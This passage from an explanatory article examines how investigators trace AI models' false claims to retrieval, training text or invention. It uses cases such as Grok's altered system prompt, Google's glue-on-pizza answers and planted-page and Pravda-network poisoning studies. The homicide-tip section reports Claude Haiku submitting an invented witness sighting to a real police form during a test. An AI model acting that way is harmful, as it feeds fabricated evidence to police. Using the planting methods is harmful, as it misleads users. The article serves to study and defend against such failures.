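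*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspect references in computing education papers and confirmed that 30 were invented. An investigator with a single reference has to check it by hand, first by searching for the exact title, then by checking the contents page of the journal issue and the authors' own lists of publications. A dead link may have worked once, so it is worth looking for the address in a web archive.

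Even if a reference certainly doesn't exist, the assistant may not have invented it, because it could have copied it from a paper it retrieved. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

### Error rates with and without search

Published error rates give a rough idea of how common invention is, although they also include errors from documents and training text. The rates are much lower with search. Elite Content Marketer, a marketing site that cites an OpenAI report from August 2025, gives o4-mini's hallucination rate on one benchmark as 5.1% with web access and 37.7% without. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims by gpt-5-thinking were incorrect in ChatGPT conversations with browsing available,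 compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o.

The blog Live in the Future lists hallucination rates for models from earlier in 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The rates are 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's 86% is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions it either got wrong or declined to answer. It can't be a share of all questions, because the blog also gives the model's accuracy as 57%. Wrong answers would then make up about 37% of all questions.

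### The Holmen complaint

A false answer can contain true details, and finding sources for them doesn't explain the rest. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on his behalf. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Holmen asked Norway's data protection authority to fine the company.

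Splitting the answer into parts shows why a search for its source could mislead:

| Part of the answer | Where it could have come from |
|---|---|
| His name | The question |
| His home town and children | Web pages, training text or details he had given ChatGPT |
| A father who kills his sons | Reports of crimes by other people |
| A 21-year sentence | The same reports, since this is Norway's usual maximum |
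| That Holmen was this father | No known source |

Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* suggests that ChatGPT fitted Holmen into a pattern it had learned from crime stories, but calls this speculation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* also describes the origin of the false claims as unclear.

When Neowin asked the same question later, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer about people with similar names. Neowin concluded that OpenAI had changed the system, but random sampling or a web search could also explain a single different answer. The original log would contain anything ChatGPT had retrieved and any details about Holmen carried over from earlier conversations. If repeated runs of the same model version gave the same home town but different crimes, ChatGPT very probably invented the crime.

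### Where invention meets training text

A useful rule is to count a claim as supported only if some text makes the same connection between its parts. Many texts may mention Holmen's town, and many may describe a murder, but at least one must connect the murder to him. A looser rule that accepted the separate parts or words as support would leave no claim unsupported, since even an invented claim draws those from training. A rule that required a word-for-word match would be too strict, because it would treat an accurate paraphrase of the guidebook as an invention.

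This rule leaves difficult cases, such as when a model gives the year construction began as the opening date. The claim isn't on any page, so by the definition used here it is unsupported generation. But without the pages about the construction, the model would probably have given another year. The best verdict would include both the lack of a source and the probable influence of those pages. Models can also learn facts that aren't stated in any sentence, as the retraining experiments showed, so a claim without a source isn't necessarily a random guess.

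The boundary also moves over time, because people may publish what a model invented. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the references they classed as hallucinated were still there. Their check accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so an invented reference that enough authors copy could pass as real. If a later model learns the reference from those papers and repeats it, the error will come from pretraining, even though an earlier model made it up.

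## Investigations by companies that hold the logs

A company that runs an assistant can see what the model received before it made a false claim, and can usually run the same input again. The company also decides how much of this evidence to publish. Google, xAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained bad outputs, but outsiders could check only part of each explanation.

### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. People soon shared screenshots of strange answers, including advice to use glue to stick cheese to pizza. In Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, head of search Liz Reid attributed the glue advice to sarcastic or joking forum posts. MediaPost reported in *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* that some of the strange answers came from spoof comments about ten years old.

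Google therefore named retrieval as the origin. Reid wrote that AI Overviews generally don't make things up, because Google built them to show only information that top web results support. According to Reid, they go wrong when the system misreads a question, misses a nuance in a web page or finds few good pages on a topic, a problem called a data void. Hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and hardly any serious pages covered the question. But a geology software company had republished a satirical piece on the subject, and the AI Overview linked to it.

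Outsiders could compare the glue advice with the forum jokes. A match is strong evidence, because very few pages recommend glue on pizza. But it is weaker than the match in Germain's hot-dog experiment, because the comment had been online for ten years and could also have been in the model's training text. Google could have tested this by asking the question with retrieval off, or with only the comment removed. Reid doesn't mention either test.

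Google's records should also show whether an answer ever appeared. Reid wrote that many of the screenshots were fakes, including some with dangerous advice about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, and encouraged anyone who saw one to run the search themselves. Repeating the search is a poor test because Google can give different answers to the same search, and the company was removing bad answers at the time.

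Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum posts. But when a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza", the AI Overview again recommended glue. 9to5Google reports that the new answer drew on news articles about the original mistake, and that The Verge got the same result. Forum jokes therefore can't be the whole explanation. The system also repeated advice that the articles reported as a mistake, perhaps because the query implied that glue belongs on pizza. No AI Overview appeared when 9to5Google tried the search, so by then outsiders could no longer repeat the test.

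Blaming forums and rare questions suited Google, because it made the errors look like ordinary search problems. But Google also accepted part of the fault by listing its ability to interpret satire among the things it had to improve.

### Grok's changed instructions

The context usually starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model and that users normally don't see. A change to these instructions can affect every answer at once.

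On May 14, 2025, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes Grok answering a question about a picture of a dog with a long response about killings of white farmers. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the question was about a baseball player's statistics. When users objected, Grok apologized and then brought up the supposed genocide again.

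xAI announced the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said that the change had bypassed its normal review of prompt edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company presumably had each version of the prompt and a record of who had edited it. It restored the earlier version.

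The pattern of answers fits this explanation. Questions about dogs and baseball would retrieve different pages, so a single bad document is an unlikely cause. Pretraining is also unlikely, because the behavior started suddenly and lasted only a few hours. But a newly fine-tuned model, or software that added the same page to every context, could have produced the same pattern. To rule these out, an investigator would need the logged input or a test of the same questions with the old and new prompts.

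Grok's explanations were little help. SpaceDaily quotes a reply in which Grok wrote that xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide". According to eWeek, Grok also wrote that nobody had programmed it to discuss the topic. A model can repeat instructions that are in its context, but it can also make up a plausible reason for its behavior. If xAI had removed the instruction before Grok gave the second answer, the model had no record of it.

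On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect of the same change, which reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream accounts. If so, the instruction led to a false claim whose details came from somewhere else. Something similar may have happened in July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed another instruction. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, says the prompt changes seemed to encourage Grok to reproduce toxic content, and notes that developers train such models on unfiltered text from the web.

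After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can now read them, but they can't confirm that a published prompt is the one the model received. A company can also change a model's answers without changing the prompt. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed.

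The pattern of answers supports a change to the whole system, but it can't show who ordered the change, so the word "unauthorized" needs separate evidence. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same claims about South Africa, so xAI had a strong interest in presenting the edit as one employee's misconduct. It had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for a prompt change that protected Musk and Trump from criticism. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved in the May change.

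### Faults on Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), this looked like normal variation at first. On September 12, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had found the causes and taken steps to address each. Five days later it published a technical post-mortem.

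The post-mortem named three separate faults in the systems that run the model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, these faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often.

The footbridge example shows how a fault in choosing words could produce a false claim. Suppose the model correctly gives 1934 a probability of 0.70, 1931 a probability of 0.25 and all other years 0.05 together. If faulty software drops the most likely token before it draws one, the chance of 1931 rises to 0.25/0.30, or 83%. The model's weights and the retrieved pages are the same as before, and the model still favors the right year. (This is an invented fault, and the complaints about Claude concerned quality in general, not a particular false date.)

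Anthropic could compare answers from different servers and times. Users saw only the answers and couldn't choose which hardware handled their requests. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, so two people who asked the same question might have used different ones. A user who saved a bad answer could check whether its date fell within the incident, but a matching date wouldn't show that a fault had affected that answer.

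Anthropic, too, had an interest in the cause it named, because an accidental fault is easier to admit than a decision to save money by giving customers worse answers. Outsiders couldn't rule out such a decision from the answers alone. But Anthropic also admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems, and a company looking for a convenient excuse would probably not choose three unrelated faults that it had missed for weeks.

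### Ruling out instructions and serving faults first

The causes that xAI and Anthropic named fall outside the three origins. The assistant doesn't retrieve its system prompt, and the prompt isn't part of the training text. A claim stated in the prompt isn't unsupported generation either, because the prompt is in the context. A serving fault can change an answer even when all the text involved is correct.

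Both can also distort the tests for the three origins, as these invented examples show:

| Cause | What the investigator sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt states that the footbridge opened in 1931 | The assistant still answers 1931 with retrieval off | Blaming pretraining |
| The system prompt tells the model to distrust official websites | The assistant follows the hobbyist's blog instead of the town council's page | Blaming only the blog |
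| A fault makes the software choose unlikely tokens | Ten runs give several different years | Concluding that the model was guessing |
| A fault affected only the original run | 1931 disappears in a re-run without the blog | Blaming the blog |

An investigator should therefore check the instructions and the serving software before testing documents or searching the training text. An investigator with access to the logs should first compare the system prompt with the previous version and replay the question with each, then run the same input several times with the same model version on a server that works properly. If the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.25 but the year appears in eight of ten answers, the fault is probably in the step that samples tokens.

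Outsiders can look for the same false claim in answers to unrelated questions, or for a sudden rise in complaints on the same day. They can also ask the model the question through an API with their own instructions. If it still answers 1931 with retrieval off, the app's system prompt wasn't necessary for the error. If the error disappears, the prompt may have caused it, but the app and the API may differ in other ways.

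### The false homicide tip

On July 18, 2026, during an Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. The test required the model to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It did not involve a deployed assistant, although Anthropic also sells the model to customers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the incident on October 9.

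ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the text of the tip. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. But Anthropic noted that the page did not describe the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

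Each part of the tip has a different origin:

| Part of the tip | Where it could have come from |
|---|---|
| The street | The web page |
| The form of a witness's tip | Crime reports and similar training text |
| The description | Nothing on the page |
| The memory of seeing someone | No source, because the model had not witnessed anything |

The page can't be the source of the claim because it doesn't contain the description. News reports in the training text might have described a suspect in the same murder, but they couldn't have reported a sighting by Claude. Under the rule that a source must connect the parts of a claim in the same way, the sighting is unsupported generation. Most invented claims are harder to identify because a search can miss a source.

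The police could check part of Anthropic's account. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. This independently confirms that the tip was submitted, but the account of the test itself came from Anthropic, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) makes clear. The police can also check that the page lacked a description, if they have kept it as it was in July. The public can't, because neither Anthropic nor the police have named the case.

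According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the tip had been in Anthropic's test logs for 72 days when the company found it on September 28. The log made the investigation possible, but it couldn't start until someone noticed the entry.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also said that Claude seemed to be "producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though further analysis might change this view. This explanation is plausible, since Claude left the name and contact fields empty and wrote only vague sentences. But Claude also submitted the form to a real police department. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

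The instructions may therefore help to explain why the model sent the tip, even though they didn't supply the sighting. Anthropic could test its interpretation by replaying the logged run on a copy of the website with different instructions. If the model stopped inventing sightings when told that real people would read the form, this would support the idea that it wrote the text as an example, though the sighting would still have no source.

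### Allowing for the company's interest

A company's explanation is evidence, but its strength depends on how much more likely the company is to give that explanation when it is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to a match between a claim and a web page. Suppose a company would name a convenient cause 90% of the time when it was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't. The company's statement then multiplies the odds that the cause is real by only 90/60, or 1.5. If the company would name an embarrassing cause 50% of the time when it was real and 5% of the time when it wasn't, its statement multiplies the odds by ten.

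The statements from xAI and Anthropic are better evidence of what happened than of why, because even an embarrassing explanation can be the most convenient one available. xAI's admission that someone had bypassed its review process made the company look careless, but an order from management would have looked worse. Anthropic suggested that Claude was writing example content, which is less alarming than Claude deliberately deceiving the police.

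Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underscored the need for independent verification. For the homicide tip, a useful first step would be to let someone outside the company read the saved page and confirm that it contained no description.

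## Investigations by outsiders

People outside the company can't replay a saved context or read the system prompt. But they often know when a false claim first appeared online, and they can publish an invented claim to see which assistants repeat it. They can also ask a question before and after a correction comes out, try it with search on and off, or put it to several companies' models. These methods sometimes rule out an origin, but they rarely narrow the possibilities to one.

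### What dates can rule out

Outsiders can compare when the claim first appeared in public, when the model's training text ends (its training cutoff) and when the assistant gave the answer. Suppose the hobbyist's blog first gave 1931 as the footbridge's opening date in March 2026, and the model's cutoff is June 2025. If no other page has the error, the model can't have learned it in pretraining. If the assistant was already giving that date in February 2026, the blog isn't the source of that answer, and the blogger may have copied the date from the assistant.

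If the blog post dates from 2019, its age doesn't show where the model got the false claim, because the model could have learned it in training or found it through search. An outsider then needs a closed-book run, with search turned off, if the assistant allows one. Published training cutoffs are also approximate, and developers sometimes add newer text in later training. The claim may also be older than the oldest page an investigator finds, since that page may be a copy of one that has gone offline.

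Investigators can avoid that last problem by inventing the claim, as Germain did with the hot-dog championship. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues did the same with 56 harmless topics in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). One of their claims was that small aircraft are always red. They first checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing on each topic, then published one page per topic with made-up details as markers, such as the name of a nonexistent professor. They collected answers from three assistants 25 days later.

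Of the 504 answers, 31% contained the planted material or a link to it. The rate depended heavily on where the page was:

| Location of the page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google for indexing | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is a control. ChatGPT had written the pages on the researchers' instructions, so it might have generated the same details again when asked about the topic. It never did so for the 15 topics in this row, so when a planted detail appeared in an answer, the page was almost certainly the source. ChatGPT could not have learned the details from the pages during pretraining, because Guerra and colleagues tested the same version that had written them.

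Five answers, all from Gemini, used planted details without linking to the page. An investigator who checked only the citations would have missed them.

If one assistant repeats a claim and another doesn't, their search systems may simply have found different pages. In the table, ChatGPT picked up pages on the new, indexed websites three times as often as Gemini, but pages on the established website only half as often.

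### Bixonimania

In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much. Tangermann, citing a report in *Nature*, writes in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies of the disease to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. Chatbots then told users that the disease was real, as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* also reports.

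Told this way, the story makes the fake studies look like the source. The dates show that they can't have been, at least for the first answers:

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March | Blog posts about bixonimania appear |
| 13 April | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini repeat the claim |
| 26 April | The first fake preprint appears |
| 6 May | The second fake preprint appears |

Copilot and Gemini were describing the disease 13 days before the first preprint appeared and 23 days before the second. The blog posts were the only planted texts online at that point, though the preprints may have influenced later answers.

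The posts had been up for 29 days, which is long enough for a search engine to index them but very short for pretraining. Developers must collect and filter the text, train the model for weeks or months and then test it. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, for example, with training text that ended in December 2023. Google indexed the pages of Guerra and colleagues within two days if they were on the established website or had been submitted. If Copilot and Gemini got bixonimania from the blog posts, they almost certainly found them through search.

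The chatbots may not have needed the posts, though. The question supplies the name, and a model can write something plausible about a rare condition from a medical-sounding word, so an answer that only describes bixonimania as a rare disorder is weak evidence of retrieval. An answer that attributes it to screens is much stronger evidence, because nothing in the name suggests screens. The best control would have been to ask the same chatbots before 15 March. Failing that, an investigator could ask them about ten other made-up diseases, as in the test with invented towns.

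Perplexity, an AI search engine, added that the disease affected one in 90,000 people. Investigators have to trace this number separately, since an assistant can retrieve information about a disease but invent a statistic about it. They can search the planted texts for "90,000" and for any figures from which the model could have calculated the rate. For an answer given before 26 April, only the blog posts are relevant. A match would make retrieval very likely, since a guess would be unlikely to produce that number. If none of the texts contains the rate or figures that would yield it, Perplexity probably made it up. The team's two studies are no longer on the preprint server, so anyone checking now needs saved copies.

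Newer models may have learned the name bixonimania from articles about the hoax, so timing can no longer show whether their answers about it come from pretraining or retrieval.

### Asking again after a correction

Investigators can also compare a model's answers before and after a correction is published. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutrally worded questions just before it published each fact check, then repeating them afterward. Its reporters recorded 39 major errors in the first five months.

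Some answers improved. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro had called a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window real, but all three corrected themselves after the fact check. Grok also stopped describing an AI-generated image of burning ambulances as real, and referred to Full Fact's article. Other errors remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted a fake image of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

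If an answer changes within days and refers to the new article, the model very probably retrieved the correction, but that doesn't explain the original error. Before the fact check, Grok might have found social media posts that presented the ambulance picture as real, or it might have guessed. Full Fact's article could have corrected the answer in either case, so adding a page reveals less about the cause of the first answer than removing one would.

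The article may not have caused the improvement. Answers vary from run to run, and other news organizations may have debunked the same claim that week. Asking each question ten times before the article and ten times after would deal with the variation. To check for the influence of other coverage, Full Fact could ask about similar claims that nobody had checked yet and see whether those answers improved too.

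OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, which isn't the usual ChatGPT experience, and had supplied links to social media posts rather than the images. Google called the Gemini models out of date and reported that its website "consistently debunked" the claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so the result doesn't show how the website would have responded earlier.

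Full Fact's examples also show that agreement between models can be some evidence of where a false claim came from. ChatGPT wrongly matched a video of a fire in Glasgow to footage that an Israeli outlet had posted on October 26, 2024, and a Gemini model also called it old footage from October 2024. Unless the date was in the material they were given, two independent guesses would rarely land on the same month, so both models probably drew on the same or similar text. The answers about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan look like separate mistakes, since Grok called the picture real, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. However, agreement can't distinguish retrieval from pretraining, because the models search the same web and learn from much of the same text.

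A correction can also reach a model through training. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* tested four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models correctly rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the rest. This gap alone is weak evidence, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that many other people have written about. Stronger evidence is that the models' answers echoed the vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections were available during the models' training windows.

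An investigator could use the same idea to trace an error if several dated versions of a model are still available. The investigator would turn search off and ask each version about the footbridge. If the versions trained before the old guidebook went online answer 1934 and the later ones answer 1931, the guidebook is a plausible source of the error, although newer versions also differ from older ones in many other ways.

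### DuckDuckGo and the death of Donald Trump

In 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo, which adds AI summaries to its results, falsely reported that Donald Trump had died. The false report alone doesn't establish where the claim came from. People have written so much about Trump that a hoax or a joke about his death could have been in the search results, the training text or both. The model could also have misread an accurate page about someone else.

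Unlike bixonimania, this claim contains no unusual word or number that would lead back to one page. To trace it, an outsider would need the links that came with the answer, copies of those pages from the same day, and several repeats of the search.

Outsiders may have only a short time to repeat a search. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a DuckDuckGo spokesperson says the company asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously". Bing no longer generates AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR sent to its owner, Microsoft. These changes protect later users, but they prevent outsiders from testing the original failure. A missing summary doesn't reveal the cause of the error either, since a company can suppress a summary without finding out what went wrong.

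### The Pravda network

The longest public argument about where an assistant's false claims come from concerns a group of pro-Kremlin websites known as the Pravda network. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Researchers suspect that it is writing for AI models more than for people, and call this "LLM grooming". The term applies whether the articles enter a model's training text or turn up when an assistant searches the web.

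In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticized the report for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers even when they flagged the claim as disinformation.

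They ran their own test in April 2025. Four chatbots, each used from Britain and from Switzerland, answered 13 prompts four times per location, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims, and five were closely based on obscure Pravda stories. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, usually with a caution or as one side of "conflicting reports".

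The counting rules probably don't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%. Even if every answer that supported a false claim or linked to Pravda counted as a failure, the total would be at most 51 of 416, or 12%. The choice of prompts and chatbots probably matters as well.

Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. The other 17 might have drawn on Pravda pages they didn't cite, other websites, training text or the wording of the question. Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda links, but the percentages imply that Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers.

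Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, as Google did for its answer about eating rocks. Their main evidence is that all 34 Pravda links came from the ten narrow prompts rather than the three broad ones. If grooming had worked, they argue, the links should have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They also consider invention unlikely because several chatbots supported the same false claims.

That last argument is weaker than it looks because the prompts reflected the claims. A chatbot could support a claim just by agreeing with the user, so two chatbots could support the same false claim without a common source.

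### Whether narrow prompts can settle the dispute

The argument from narrow prompts has a bigger problem, because a data void and deliberate manipulation can both be present. Manipulation is one reason a bad page might fill the void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes LLM grooming as an attempt to target data voids. Each page that Guerra and colleagues planted also involved both a void and manipulation, since they chose a topic with little coverage and then published a false page about it.

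The table compares what each explanation predicts:

| Explanation | Narrow prompts, search on | Broad prompts, search on | Narrow prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda's pages happen to fill a data void | Links to Pravda | Few links | The claim mostly disappears |
| Pravda deliberately targets data voids | Links to Pravda | Few links | The claim mostly disappears |
| The model learned Pravda's claims in training | False claims, with or without links | Few false claims, because the training text also contains many rebuttals | The claim remains |

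The first two rows are identical, so no set of prompts can distinguish them. The third differs from them only when search is off, but Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary web versions. Their count of links measures retrieval, so it can't rule out that Pravda's text had an effect in training.

One would also expect the result for broad prompts from a model that had learned both the propaganda and the reporting against it. News organizations had covered the Bucha massacre in detail, and in a NewsGuard test described by Lawfare, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. Three heavily debunked claims are therefore a poor test of whether propaganda has influenced a model on less-covered subjects.

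An investigator has to look at the network instead of the chatbots to distinguish between the first two rows. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Pravda's sites mostly translate and republish pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. That is a fair point, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without targeting them.

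The publisher's intent may not matter much to someone tracing a single false answer. If the claim disappears when the Pravda page is gone, it came from retrieval. A retrieved claim may also remain, because Pravda copies its stories from other sites that a search could find instead.

Their finding that people rarely get such answers to ordinary questions is better supported than their explanation for it. A later test is consistent with the finding. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and the chatbots debunked about three quarters of them. Half the questions assumed the falsehood was true. All six chatbots rejected the premise of one such question, which asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

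In the NPR test, Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, and it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated its branding. If the question didn't mention *Le Point*, Meta AI very probably took the attribution from the campaign's material or from someone's account of it.

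NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a claim. Those sources may have misled the model. But they would also be more common on topics with little good reporting, where Claude might have done badly anyway.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of false answers on news topics rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, as chatbots adopted live web search. NewsGuard attributes the rise partly to search. This is consistent with experiments by Joren and colleagues, in which models declined fewer questions once they had documents. But the models and the news also changed during that year, so the year-to-year comparison is much weaker evidence than a test of the same model on the same questions with search on and off.

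### Pravda and the training text

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for evidence that the Pravda network's content reaches AI models through their training data. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived roughly 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. This is a tiny share of the archive, since a single monthly crawl covers about 2 billion pages, but it could be a large share of what has been written about an obscure claim.

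Developers can still leave archived pages out of their training text, as TildeOpen's developers did with Pravda's domains. DFRLab therefore also ran extraction tests. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base because few base models of that size are public.

| Campaign | Pages in Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
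| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 from 2023 | No text reproduced |
| The Pravda network, English-language site | 37 by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | No meaningful test possible |

Llama's training text ends in December 2023. Eleven months later, Common Crawl's whole archive still had only 37 of the Pravda network's English articles, so the model can have learned almost nothing from Pravda through Common Crawl. If it failed to reproduce a Pravda article from 2025, that would show only that the article was published after the model's cutoff. The test result doesn't apply to models with later cutoffs, which could have trained on thousands of these pages.

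The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Llama's training text. Like any extraction, it doesn't show which copy the model learned from, or whether an assistant built on Llama would repeat the biolabs claim when asked about it.

DFRLab takes the failure with Reliable Russian News as a sign that archived text isn't necessarily included in the training data. TildeOpen's filtering supports this, but the failed test is weak evidence for it. The experiments with OLMo 2 showed that models usually can't reproduce even the passages they trained on. The RT article may have been easier to extract because the archive held so many copies of it.

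Researchers have built a stronger case for the training route with Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, combined several kinds of evidence:

- They compared five-word sequences and found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in an open training collection, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated media. This was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia.
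- Commercial models completed 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from these media, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text.
- The researchers gave Llama 2 13B extra pretraining on state media. With as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.
- When people compared commercial models' answers to the same questions, they rated the Chinese answer as more favorable to China than the English one in 75.3% of cases.

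The extra pretraining is the most important step for tracing, because the researchers changed the training text and measured the result. It shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't prove that state media caused the pattern in commercial models, which also learned from other Chinese text and went through later training. The experiments also measured how favorable the answers were, which a broad mass of text can shift more easily than it can change a single date or accusation.

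Retrieval can slant answers in the same direction as pretraining. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that giving models a country's state media shifted their answers on territorial disputes toward that country's claims. State media also made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web pages in a large training collection, compared with 0.19% of the English ones in 2025. A slanted answer in Uyghur could therefore come from retrieval, pretraining or both.

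Outsiders could test Pravda in a similar way. They could take an open model whose training cutoff predates the network's growth, pretrain it further on Pravda articles, and ask about the network's obscure claims with search off. A second copy, trained further on the same amount of ordinary news, would be the control. If only the first copy repeated the claims, that would show training on Pravda's text can plant them in a model. To find out whether this had already happened in a particular assistant, outsiders would still need to examine its training text or test it with search off on claims that appeared only in Pravda articles.

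## How reliable a verdict can be

Researchers can measure how often a test gives the wrong origin only on cases where they already know the right one. They can retrain a model without some of its text, plant a fact and check whether a method finds it, or ask people to label the cause. A method that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another.

### Retraining, planted facts and human labels

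Retraining is closest to the definition of a cause used here. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw many random portions of the training text, train a model on each, and record how likely each model is to give the answer in question. The attribution method predicts the same results by adding up its scores for the documents in each portion. The LDS compares the two:

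LDS = average, over all questions, of the rank correlation between predicted and actual results

A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order. According to *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, the comparison takes hundreds of training runs.

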